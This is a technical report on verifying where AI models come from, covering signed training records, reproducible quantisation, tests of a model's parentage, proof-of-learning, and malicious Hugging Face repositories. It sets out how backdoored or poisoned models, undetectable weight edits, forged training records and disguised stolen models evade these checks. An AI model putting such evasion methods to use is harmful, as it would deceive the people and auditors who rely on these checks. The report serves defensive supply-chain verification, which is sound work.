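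The restrictions are a much bigger obstacle than the overhead. The platform trains only classification and regression models on tables and images, in TensorFlow. Users can't run their own scripts or bring another library until the operators have reviewed it and built it in. Larkfield couldn't fine-tune its chat model there. *AIBoMGen* presents the platform as a proof of concept, not a production service. The platform's records cover only the training step, and a model's record isn't automatically linked to its parent's.

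*AIBoMGen* argues that custom code would undermine the guarantees because it could bypass or falsify the record. This seems too strict. SLSA's Level 3 allows customers to run their own build steps, as long as the service isolates those steps from the signing key and from other runs. A training service could likewise hash the inputs before the customer's code starts, hash the output after it stops, and sign the record from another machine.

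The fixed workflow does make the record easier to interpret. If Larkfield ran its own script on such a service, the record would establish that this script, given these datasets, produced these weights. But the script might have ignored the datasets and copied out weights hidden among its own files, so somebody would have to read it. Any accuracy figures the script reported would also be Larkfield's own claims. With a fixed workflow, reviewers read the code once and can rely on it for every model.

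### TAIBOM: passing statements between organisations

A training service observes one run, but several organisations usually share the work. *TAIBOM*, presented at a workshop in October 2025, defines linked, signed descriptions that each organisation can pass to the next.

Suppose an outside company had collected Larkfield's web pages. It would sign a description of the dataset that gives its hash, source, access date and licence. Larkfield would combine this dataset with its others in a "data pack" and sign a description of the training system that refers to the pack and the training code. Larkfield would also sign the resulting weights and a configuration that links them to their training data. Whoever runs the assistant would sign a description that refers to the configuration and the server's code. Ashby could then follow the references from the running system back to the web pages, checking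 a signature at each step, without access to anyone else's computers.

The code descriptions include software bills of materials, so Ashby can search for models trained with a flawed library as well as servers that run it now.

*TAIBOM* assumes that every component is verifiable and doesn't define what to do when one isn't. If the web-data company never signed anything, Larkfield could hash the pages on arrival and sign its own description of them. The chain would look complete to a program, but it would begin with Larkfield, and Ashby would have to trust Larkfield's account of where the pages came from. Ashby's software would need to distinguish a supplier's own statement from one a customer wrote in its place, and report the origin as unknown when the customer wrote it.

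If the web-data company later discovers poisoned pages in a dataset it has signed, its signature and every description that refers to it remain valid. *TAIBOM* leaves the withdrawal of such statements to future work. Larkfield's recall would therefore still depend on somebody sending a warning and on customers searching their records.

The paper lists detecting poisoned data among the framework's uses, but comparing hashes detects only changes made after signing. It evaluates the framework by comparing its features with those of other formats, without measurements. It also describes SPDX as lacking a schema for datasets, although SPDX 3.0 has a profile for them. For very large datasets, it suggests hashing only a sample of the blocks, but a 1% sample would miss a single altered block 99% of the time. Training has to read the whole dataset anyway, so hashing all of it seems practical.

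### A draft standard for the whole lifecycle

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of five signed records, covering the training data, the weights, the quantised version if there is one, the deployment, and each answer the model gives. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the training data.

The training-data record contains the root of a hash tree over every document. The provider can then prove that one document was in the data without revealing the others. A publisher in a copyright dispute would often want proof that the provider had not used a document, but this kind of tree doesn't allow that. A provider could also train on a document and leave it out of the tree.

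The first version, dated 31 March 2026, has gaps that matter for a company like Larkfield. The record for the weights refers to the training data but has no fields for the training code, the settings or a parent model, so it can't properly describe a fine-tuned model. The record's hash also doesn't cover the tokenizer or chat template. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* finds further omissions in the step that describes quantisation.

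All five records also come from the provider. In the draft's example of a training-data record, the provider states that it licensed everything and that screening for poison flagged no documents. Nobody else has checked these statements. Sharif acknowledges that whoever obtains the provider's main key can forge the entire chain.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that is far from being a standard. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* lists the second version, from 26 August 2026, as an individual submission that the IETF has not taken into any of its publication streams. A related draft, IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), would put claims about a model's integrity and training data into the tokens that secure hardware uses to identify itself.

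### One file for every record

Example Lab's release could now include a signature, a training record, a bill of materials and several test results, each in its own file. An OMS signature file holds only one statement, and OpenSSF expects a model with a long history to accumulate dozens of these files. Version 2 of OMS is meant to combine all the statements in one file.

ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, worked through how this could operate. Every statement has the model's root hash as its subject and takes up one line of a shared text file. The producer adds the first lines: a signature, a training record and a bill of materials. A hub could add its own signature on receiving the model, though Hugging Face had no such feature when ralphbean wrote. A customer's security team then checks the existing lines and adds its verdict, and a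 quality team adds its test results. The production server loads the model only if it finds the lines it requires.

Anyone who can edit the file can delete a line without invalidating the remaining signatures. If Larkfield's quality team had recorded a failed test, an intruder could remove that line and leave a file of valid approvals. The remedy is to require a signed pass rather than treat the absence of a recorded failure as a pass. SLSA similarly recommends that removing an optional field should not turn a rejection into an approval. A producer could instead sign the whole file, but then a customer who removed one statement would also have to discard the producer's signature.

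In July 2026 OpenSSF had still not settled the format, and version 2 could not go ahead without it. Maruseac was concerned about deletion, and also that some tools wouldn't support every type of statement. He hopes to load the finished records into GUAC, a program that maps how software artefacts depend on each other. GUAC could then list every model trained on a bad dataset, as Larkfield's recall query did, or generate a bill of materials from the signed records instead of from model cards.

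### Who observes the training

A training record in any of these formats is only as trustworthy as its source. That source can be the company that trained the model, a separate service that ran the job, or hardware that measures the training software.

| Observer | Whom the reader has to trust | What the record can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | The company and its staff | Honest mistakes, changes after signing | A company that lies |
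| A separate service | The service's operator and its software | A customer who misreports inputs or swaps the output | A dishonest operator, harmful data or code that the service accurately recorded |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the measured software | An operator who altered that software | Flaws in the hardware, the same harmful data or code |

Suppose that Larkfield trained its chat model on letters that customers had asked it to delete, and wanted to hide this from Ashby. If Larkfield signed its own training record, it could leave the letters out. A separate service would have hashed every dataset it received, so Larkfield would have to hide the letters under a misleading label, such as "letters-2". The hash would still be accurate, and only an auditor with access to the data could discover that the label was misleading.

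Larkfield could also train on the letters elsewhere, then give the resulting model to the service as the "base model". The service would truthfully record a harmless second run. The recorded hash of the base model wouldn't match anything Example Lab had published, but Ashby would discover this only by tracing each input to a source it trusts. Hardware-backed records require the same check.

The main benefit of secure hardware is that users don't have to trust the service's operator. *AIBoMGen* describes three systems that use it. Atlas uses secure Intel processors and writes its records to a transparency log. Laminator issues signed statements about a model's training and behaviour. AICert uses a security chip to link the settings, dataset hashes and final weights to the software that started on the machine, but supports fine-tuning only in one predefined package. *AIBoMGen*, which presents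 a competing design, objects that secure processors add cost, tie users to particular hardware and have a history of leaks. However, it also proposes adding secure hardware to its own platform later so that users could run more of their own code.

The most useful improvement for Larkfield would be a separate training service, which could be internal if a different team ran it and held the signing key. An internal service would protect the company from its own engineers and from intruders who stole their passwords. Ashby would gain less, since Larkfield would still control both teams. If Ashby needs independent evidence, the contract should name an outside service as the builder.

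Few customers can get signed training records yet, because most training platforms don't produce them. *AIBoMGen* lists Google Colab, AWS SageMaker and Kaggle Notebooks among the platforms that generate no signed evidence during training. NVIDIA and Kaggle, the early adopters that OpenSSF named in July 2026, were using signatures on finished models, which don't record how the models were trained. OpenSSF named no large producer that publishes signed training records, and Maruseac described signed provenance for every artefact as an ideal that might be a few years away. Some producers may keep such records internally, but a customer who downloads an open-weight model today should expect at most a signature on the finished model.

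## Testing whether a model really comes from its stated source

Few models come with a signed training record, so a buyer often has only the publisher's claim about where a model came from. An outsider can test some of these claims by experiment.

| Claim | Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| "I converted this file from that model" | Repeat the conversion and compare the bytes | The original weights and the conversion settings |
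| "I trained this model from scratch" | Look for traces of another model in its weights or answers | Both models, or at least a way to put questions to the suspect |
| "I trained this model on that data" | Repeat parts of the training | The data and the checkpoints from the training run |

### Repeating the conversion

People who run models on their own computers often download a quantised GGUF file that a third party made from the publisher's weights. Suppose Ashby's engineers download a volunteer's GGUF version of Example Lab's base model. Example Lab's signature doesn't cover that file, but the engineers could download the signed weights, quantise them with the same program and settings, and compare the two files' hashes. If the hashes match, the volunteer's file is a faithful conversion, and Ashby doesn't have to trust the volunteer. Reproducible builds allow the same check for ordinary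 software, and automated tests can rebuild, bit for bit, over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a paper from October 2026, measured how many popular GGUF files allow this check. It defines the Independent Verifiability Rate (IVR) as:

IVR = files an outsider can re-derive bit for bit ÷ files examined

The researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that contained no GGUF weights, and examined one file from each of the remaining 198. To count as verifiable, a file needed retrievable source weights, a record of the conversion program's version, the calibration file (statistics about which weights matter most) if the publisher had used one, and a record of the build environment, including the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings.

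None of the 198 met all four conditions, so the IVR was zero. The source weights and calibration data could be retrieved for 148 of them, or for 111 if the full-precision weights had to be in the repository itself. Nineteen model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, but none gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings.

GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a score of zero was almost inevitable. The score shows that publishers don't record enough information, but the files might still be reproducible. To test this, the researchers tried to re-derive eight files from four repositories of Qwen models, all converted by the same publisher. They first used only the information in the model cards, then added two settings that were missing from the cards.

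| Files | Reproduced from the card alone | With both settings, on x86 | With both settings, on Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, four-bit, three sizes | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.5, eight-bit, three sizes | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, eight-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

(x86 is the processor family in most PCs and servers, and Arm the one in phones and recent Macs.)

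One missing setting was the precision of each tensor. A label such as "Q4_K_M" names a standard mixture of precisions, but the publisher had stored some tensors more precisely than the standard. A tester can read the actual precisions from the finished file. The researchers tried to reproduce all 23 available versions of the smallest model. They reproduced none using the label alone, but all 23 after copying the actual precisions. The other missing setting controls how the processor rounds.

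The file that nobody could reproduce came from an older release of llama.cpp, which tuned itself to the processor of the machine that built it. The best attempt matched 170 of its 339 tensors. The two failures on Arm were harmless. In each, one tensor contained blocks of zeros that the two processor types store as different bytes with the same meaning, but that difference still changes the hash.

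Seven out of eight is encouraging, but the researchers chose a publisher that discloses more than most. Across the 198 repositories, they can conclude only that one can reproduce at least three of the examined files by guessing the environment.

### Why honest conversions differ

Running the same copy of llama.cpp repeatedly on one machine gives the same file. The researchers repeated each of 16 combinations of machine, build and format ten times and found no differences. Differences appear between machines, largely because of a processor instruction called fused multiply-add.

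Suppose a calculator that keeps three significant digits computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it multiplies first, it rounds 5.6088 to 5.61, subtracts 5.60 and shows 0.01. If it uses a fused multiply-add instruction, which does both operations in one step and rounds only at the end, it shows 0.0088. Both methods follow the rounding rules. By default, the Arm version of llama.cpp uses the fused instruction and the x86 version does not.

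Such small differences can change the quantised file. The program divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a short code, which is multiplied by a scale that the block shares. It tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the least error. When two scales have nearly the same error, a difference in rounding can change which one the program keeps, which also changes the stored codes. With default settings, three of the four formats tested gave different files on the two processors. Turning off the fused instruction made the files match in all four formats.

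The change barely affected the model's quality. Perplexity was 10.750 without the fused instruction and 10.744 with it, a difference within the margin of error. A proposal to turn the instruction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026. Larkfield can already turn it off itself, and should if its second engineer checks the quantisation on a different kind of machine from the first engineer's.

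Calibration files are harder to reproduce. The researchers recomputed one from the text linked from its model card, using the stated release of llama.cpp. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, though the typical difference was about 0.005%. Quantising with the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to supply the calibration file itself, and a tester needs its hash.

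### Why the converter's signature is not enough

The volunteer who made the GGUF file could sign it, but a dishonest volunteer could also sign a backdoored file. Example Lab's signature covers the original weights and the volunteer's covers the GGUF file, but neither shows that the file was made from those weights.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* proposes that the converter sign a manifest of the inputs instead: the hash of the source weights, the precision choices, the calibration file, the tokenizer and chat template, and the build environment. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and publish the result in a transparency log. Ashby wouldn't have to rebuild the file if several independent parties had already done so and reported a match. SLSA's build records already have room for these facts but don't require them. Sharif's draft standard for the AI lifecycle records a hash of the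 conversion program. The hash identifies the program, but someone with a different processor can't use it to work out how to build an equivalent.

Re-derivation tests only the conversion, so even a perfect match doesn't show that the model is safe. If the source model contains a backdoor, an honest conversion will reproduce it. An attacker can also prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until somebody quantises it, as Egashira and colleagues demonstrated for GGUF in 2025. Every rebuilder would then report a match, and the volunteer who converted the model would have done nothing wrong. A maliciously chosen calibration file would also pass, because the manifest shows which file the converter used but not whether it was harmless. Ashby should therefore run its safety tests on the quantised file, even if Example Lab has already tested the original.

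### When the bytes do not match

If the hashes differ, the tester can decode both files and measure how much each weight differs. In one comparison of two untampered conversions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 of a standard deviation. An intruder who edits a stored four-bit code has to change it by at least one step, which typically shifts the weight by 0.27 of a standard deviation, about 20 times the typical difference between the untampered conversions.

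The researchers used this gap to look for tampering by counting the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 of a standard deviation. If the tester knew which two environments had produced the files, the count could reveal random edits to as few as 0.02% of the weights. Without that knowledge, the tester had to allow for a wider range of legitimate differences, and the smallest detectable share rose to about 0.2%. In this model, an intruder could alter about two million weights without detection.

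A few chosen edits can change a model's answer, even though two million random ones might do little. The researchers edited the row of numbers that represents a single token, keeping each change too small to be included in the count. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three phrases they tried, and none of their statistics detected it. Only an exact match between two files rules out this kind of edit, because a small difference can still hide deliberate tampering.

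### Checking a random sample

A tester could save work by re-deriving only part of a file. Suppose the converter publishes the root of a hash tree over the file's *N* units, each a block of 256 weights, and an intruder has altered *m* of them. The tester then picks units at random, so the intruder can't know in advance which ones to leave alone. One check misses the tampering with probability 1 − *m*/*N*, and *k* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is therefore:

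1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*

If 0.1% of the units are altered, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed for that chance depends on the share of units altered, not on the size of the file.

| Share of units altered | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
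| 100 units out of 27 million | about 800,000 |

The last row corresponds to a seven-billion-parameter model. If the intruder had altered a single unit, the tester would have to check 95% of the file, so sampling is weakest against small, targeted edits like the one that changed the answer about "hot". Sampling also may not save much downloading, because a single hash over the source weights can't authenticate one piece of them. The tester therefore needs the whole source file, about 14 gigabytes for a model of this size. Repeating the entire conversion is usually the better choice.

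### Finding a parent in the weights

Repeating the process can't confirm the source of a fine-tuned model, because two training runs give different weights even when both follow the stated process. But fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so statistical tests can detect the remaining similarity to the parent model.

Suppose a start-up offers Larkfield a model that it claims to have trained from scratch, but Larkfield suspects the model is a fine-tuned copy of an open model with a known backdoor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this. The test relies on the order of the thousands of interchangeable units in a neural network layer. This order is arbitrary because developers start training from random weights, and shuffling the units consistently doesn't change the model's answers. Fine-tuning keeps the order,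 so unit 17 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 17 of its parent.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. It then measures how closely the positions of the paired units agree. If the models are independent, the pairing is effectively a random shuffle. A random shuffle of four units puts them all in the right place one time in 24, and a shuffle of ten does so one time in 3.6 million. Layers in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 have 11,008 of these units, so even partial agreement is very unlikely to arise by chance. The test converts the agreement into a p-value, the probability that independent models would agree at least this well, and combines the results from all the layers.

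Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. In the results they list for Llama 2's descendants, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent. The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a threshold. At one in a million, the test wrongly flags one independent pair in a million, provided that the training treated every unit alike. The test also correctly classed two models as independent when they were trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

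The test can still identify a model's origin after a lot of further training. It detected that Llemma, a mathematics model, came from Llama 2, even though Llemma had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. It also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral came from Llama 2.

If the start-up shuffles the units after fine-tuning to disguise the model's source, the positions no longer agree, and this test fails to detect the link. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights that must stay together for the model to work. The test pairs up the units of the two models twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling moves both sets in the same way, so the pairings still agree.

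This version has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, though its results on the 141 independent pairs looked like proper p-values. It detected every related pair, even when the researchers replaced one layer and retrained it from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it showed which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) offer a simpler measure that doesn't change when a layer's units are shuffled. They multiply the matrices that lead into and out of each layer's units, which cancels out the order of the units. Then they subtract a pattern that all trained models of this type share and compare what is left in each model. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

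| Model compared with the original | Score |
|---|---|
| Small test model, quantised to eight or six bits | 0.999 |
| Small test model, fine-tuned briefly | 0.980 |
| Small test model with 70% of its weights removed | at least 0.855 |
| Small test model, distilled copy | 0.002 |
| Llama 2's chat version | 0.995 |
| Code Llama, after long further training | 0.336 |
| Seven unrelated models with Llama 2's architecture | within 0.0004 of zero |

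Long training on computer code cut Code Llama's score by two-thirds but left it far above the scores of unrelated models. Someone trying to hide a stolen model might lower the score further. In an experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury deliberately altered a copy to lower its score. Bringing the score down to the level of unrelated models reduced the copy's performance by 1.5%, and keeping it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%. A thief might accept a 1.5% loss. It isn't known whether the losses would be similar for large language models.

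Both methods show that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. A good score also doesn't mean the model is safe. Ashby could decode Larkfield's GGUF file, compare it with Example Lab's base model and confirm the parent named in the bill of materials. But a copy of the base model that an intruder had fine-tuned to contain a backdoor would pass the same test.

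### Finding a parent from the answers

If the start-up won't share its weights, Larkfield can only query the model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use short random prompts and record the first token each model produces. They count how often the suspect model agrees with its alleged parent and with control models that are definitely not its ancestors. The controls are needed because unrelated models often give the same answer too. The test reports a family connection only if the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control.

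The evaluation covered two collections that together contained more than 600 models, none above four billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the connections the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false connections, because the test picked up weak similarities that had other causes. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls picked at random from the more varied collection, over 90% of the reported connections were false. A tester who suspects a medical model should therefore use other medical models as controls.

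Nikolić and colleagues (2025) sent the same plain text to every model, whereas a deployed assistant normally wraps each question in a chat template. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) retested the method under more realistic conditions, with many of the suspect models using their templates. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair; guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.556 in this test and 0.988 when every model received plain text, so the templates had been hiding the similarity between related models.

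The Stemma test uses multiple-choice exam questions, so the exact wording of an answer matters less. The tester selects 40 questions on which the original model consistently and confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely chooses. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers because unrelated models can also get the same questions right. The tester puts the questions to the suspect model, rotating the order of the options, and counts how often it makes the same mistakes. Choosing the questions requires access to the original model's internal probabilities, but the tester needs only text answers from the suspect model.

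Stemma scored 0.967 on 770 pairs of models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of the related ones. It did slightly better on a second set of pairs, in which the researchers varied the system prompts and other settings of deployed models.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough for checking one suspected model but too high for searching a whole hub. If ten of 1,000 models descend from a faulty one, Stemma would find about nine of them and also flag about ten models that don't descend from it. More than half of the flagged models would be false alarms, so the searcher would need other evidence before contacting anyone.

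Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Nikolić and colleagues tested Stemma against an opponent who tries to evade it. Stemma's questions come from a public exam collection, so a thief could train a copied model to answer them differently. A private set of questions would make this harder. Weight-based tests give stronger evidence when the weights are available.

The tests also differ in what they count as a descendant. Stemma's benchmark counts a distilled model as related to its teacher, while the two weight-based methods count it as independent because it inherited no weights. Larkfield should choose a test based on the kind of descent it needs to detect. For example, if a licence forbids training on a model's answers, distillation matters, and a weight-based test would miss it.

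A developer can also use its own training data as evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests with exact error guarantees that look for traces of the order of a model's training examples. These tests suit a company looking for copies of its own model. They require the training data, which few developers share, and either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

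### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Ancestry tests do not show whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. To check that, a verifier needs evidence from the training run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way to provide this evidence without special hardware.

The trainer saves a checkpoint of the model at regular intervals and records which examples it used between checkpoints, along with other details needed to resume training. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the checkpoint the trainer saved. The two won't match exactly, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance. Repeating every interval would mean training the whole model again, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, so the verifier checks only some intervals.

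The security of this scheme depends on how much computation a forgery takes. *Proof-of-Learning* calls a forgery dishonest if it takes less than the real training did, and argues that a thief who has only the finished model couldn't forge the checkpoints with less. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to forge them.

Researchers disproved this within months. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attack by a thief who has the finished weights. The thief invents a series of checkpoints that ends at those weights, then makes small changes to training examples until a training step on them leads from one invented checkpoint to the next. The thief must be able to modify the training data. The attack also exploits the verifier's tolerance, since each step only has to land close to the next checkpoint.

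Checking only part of the training run creates another weakness. Verifiers would normally check the intervals in which the weights changed most, so a forger can do real training for those few and fill in the rest with small, meaningless changes. A formula in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) implies that as the share of checked steps shrinks, the average computation needed to forge a step falls towards that of a single forward pass (running the model once without learning from the result). A genuine training step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass. Checking more steps increases the computation needed for both forgery and verification.

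Forgery can also hide which data a model was trained on. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if two different training records lead to the same model, nobody can tell from the records which examples the trainer used. A company accused of training on private letters could produce a valid-looking record that omits the letters.

### From proof-of-training-data to the present

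In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) changed the aim from proving that somebody had done the work of training to proving which data was used. They call any method that does this a proof-of-training-data. They also require the trainer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, so that a forger can't pick choices to suit an invented history. The verifier then checks how well each checkpoint fits the examples that supposedly came just before it. Models briefly fit recent examples unusually well, so if a checkpoint doesn't, the record is probably false.

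In their experiments, these checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but the checks are much weaker at detecting small additions to the training data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, note that a model can show the expected traces of all its declared data and still have trained on other data. Undeclared additions are the more worrying case for a supply chain, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

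Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle close this gap. They show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, so a trainer could prove every step while keeping the data and weights secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer first proves that a hidden dataset produced a hidden model. An auditor can then ask for the result of a particular calculation on the dataset and model, such as a search for copyrighted images.

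The obstacle to proofs of training is the time they take. The survey calls them substantially harder than proofs about a model's individual answers and describes the existing systems as prototypes. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes just under a second to prove each training step for a model with ten million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, an eight-billion-parameter model would need up to 800 seconds per step. The proofs would then add about nine days to a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps.

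Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, is far faster because it proves less. At every step, it records a compact fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the training program's internal state and hashes of the data. It links these records in a signed chain so that nobody can later remove or reorder them. It also replays randomly chosen steps to check that the declared training procedure leads from one record to the next. The fingerprint captures only part of the information in the weights, but to keep the fingerprint unchanged, an intruder would have to alter many weights at once, which makes the change easier to detect in a replay.

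On a model with two billion parameters, the largest tested, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. A verifier with the training data can check whether the run used or left out a particular example. Larkfield could use this if it had to show that it had left out a customer's deleted letters.

The random replays follow the same arithmetic as spot checks on a file. If Witnesses replayed 1% of the steps, it would have a 95% chance of catching a trainer who cheated in 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who cheated in a single step. A trainer who put all the undeclared data into one step would probably escape detection unless the replay rate were much higher.

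Witnesses also runs on the trainer's own computers. To stop the trainer from forging records, it puts the signing code in a deliberately obscured program, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer controls the whole machine and has months to study it. They also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead and doesn't need this assumption, but it would run more slowly. The faster version may be good enough for its main purpose, a public leaderboard where researchers show that they trained on the data they declared. A company that expects its supplier to cheat would need the slower proofs or secure hardware.

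## Controls between download and deployment

Signatures, scans and ancestry tests protect Larkfield's customers only if every model goes through them. An engineer can skip all of them by typing a model's name into a program that downloads and runs it. Larkfield therefore needs a single route from the hub to its production servers, and those servers must reject models that arrive any other way.

| Step | What Larkfield does | What can still go wrong |
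|---|---|---|
| Choose the publisher | Takes the account name from Example Lab's own website | A thief takes over Example Lab's account |
| Fix the revision | Records the commit identifier and the hash of every file | The chosen revision is already malicious |
| Quarantine | Scans and tests the files on an isolated machine | The scanner misses something |
| Copy to the internal mirror | Stores the files where few people can change them | One of those people replaces them |
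| Approve | A second employee signs a record of the exact files | An intruder steals both employees' credentials |
| Deploy | Server software rejects files without a valid approval | The approved model contains a backdoor |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier version that is still approved | The intruder already has Larkfield's passwords |

### Names that lead to the wrong model

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in "example-lab/base-8b". Anyone can register an unused account name, so an impostor only has to choose one that looks plausible.

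In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS published an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a report by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a model card copied almost word for word, with a working link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which installed a password-stealing program on Windows. The page reached first place on the site's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes.

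HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The company also found six repositories under a second account that contained nearly the same malicious script and had names suggesting versions of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. An engineer who chose models by popularity would have been drawn to the impostor, so Larkfield should ignore download counts and follow the link from the developer's website.

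A campaign that Pluto Security reported in October 2026 lasted longer. The security company found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2 and had more than 32,000 downloads in total. One of them, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model, only a script that made the victim's server mine cryptocurrency.

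The script ran only if the user had allowed custom code. Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag it, because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats rather than harmful behaviour in Python code. The site removed the first accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared a few days later. Antipov repeats the researchers' warning that a download doesn't necessarily mean an infected server. Pluto's estimate that the attacker earned about $5,000 also suggests that far fewer than 32,000 machines did much mining.

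In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explain how a program can download a stranger's model even when it uses the correct name. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. A stranger can register it, upload a model under the old model's name, and wait for programs that still use that name to download it.

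If a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, downloads of its models fail until somebody claims the name, which may warn users that something has changed. Users get no such warning if the publisher first transfers its models to another account, perhaps after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and downloads keep working. If the publisher later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect ends and users download the stranger's files instead.

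Saraf and Balassiano found several models with abandoned names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Kaggle. They registered one such name from Vertex AI and one from Azure, uploaded models containing their own code, and gained access to the machines each service used to run them. They later removed the code. Vertex AI had marked the affected models as verified, but the mark meant that the service could run them, not that the original publisher still controlled the name. Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment.

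Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, though they give no exact count. Some were well known and still worked normally because of redirects. Larkfield can check its own code for this problem by requesting every model name it contains. A "not found" error means that the model or its account may no longer exist. A redirect to a different account means the model has moved, and an engineer should check whether the old account still exists. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching comments, documentation and default settings too, because programmers often leave model names there.

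### Fixing the exact revision

The engineers can avoid many of these problems by specifying a revision as well as a name. A Hugging Face model is a Git repository, so each saved version has a commit identifier computed from its contents and history. In Python, the request looks like this, with a shortened identifier:

```python
from_pretrained("example-lab/base-8b", revision="9f3c...")
```

Without the second argument, the library fetches the latest version. A branch name such as "main" doesn't fix the version either, since its owner can move it to a new commit at any time. If a stranger took over the name "example-lab", a request for the old commit would normally fail because the stranger's repository wouldn't contain it. If the stranger had copied the original history, Larkfield would still get the original files.

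Pinning a model to a fixed revision also protects against a publisher who changes the files later, but not against problems already in that revision. According to Düzgün's dates for the Mir2k models, an engineer who had pinned the revision of 25 November would have kept the clean chat template, but also the Windows program already hidden in the file.

Pinning files and recording their hashes doesn't prevent changes to anything those files fetch from elsewhere. The Privacy Filter impostor's script got its commands from another website, so the attacker could change what it did without touching the repository. A reviewer could have pinned the script, recorded its hash and tested it while the commands were harmless.

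Larkfield should record its own SHA-256 hash of every file beside the commit identifier. The identifier specifies which version to download, but the engineer still relies on the hub or the download software to supply the matching files. Comparing the files with Larkfield's hashes removes that dependence for every download after the first.

### Quarantine and the internal mirror

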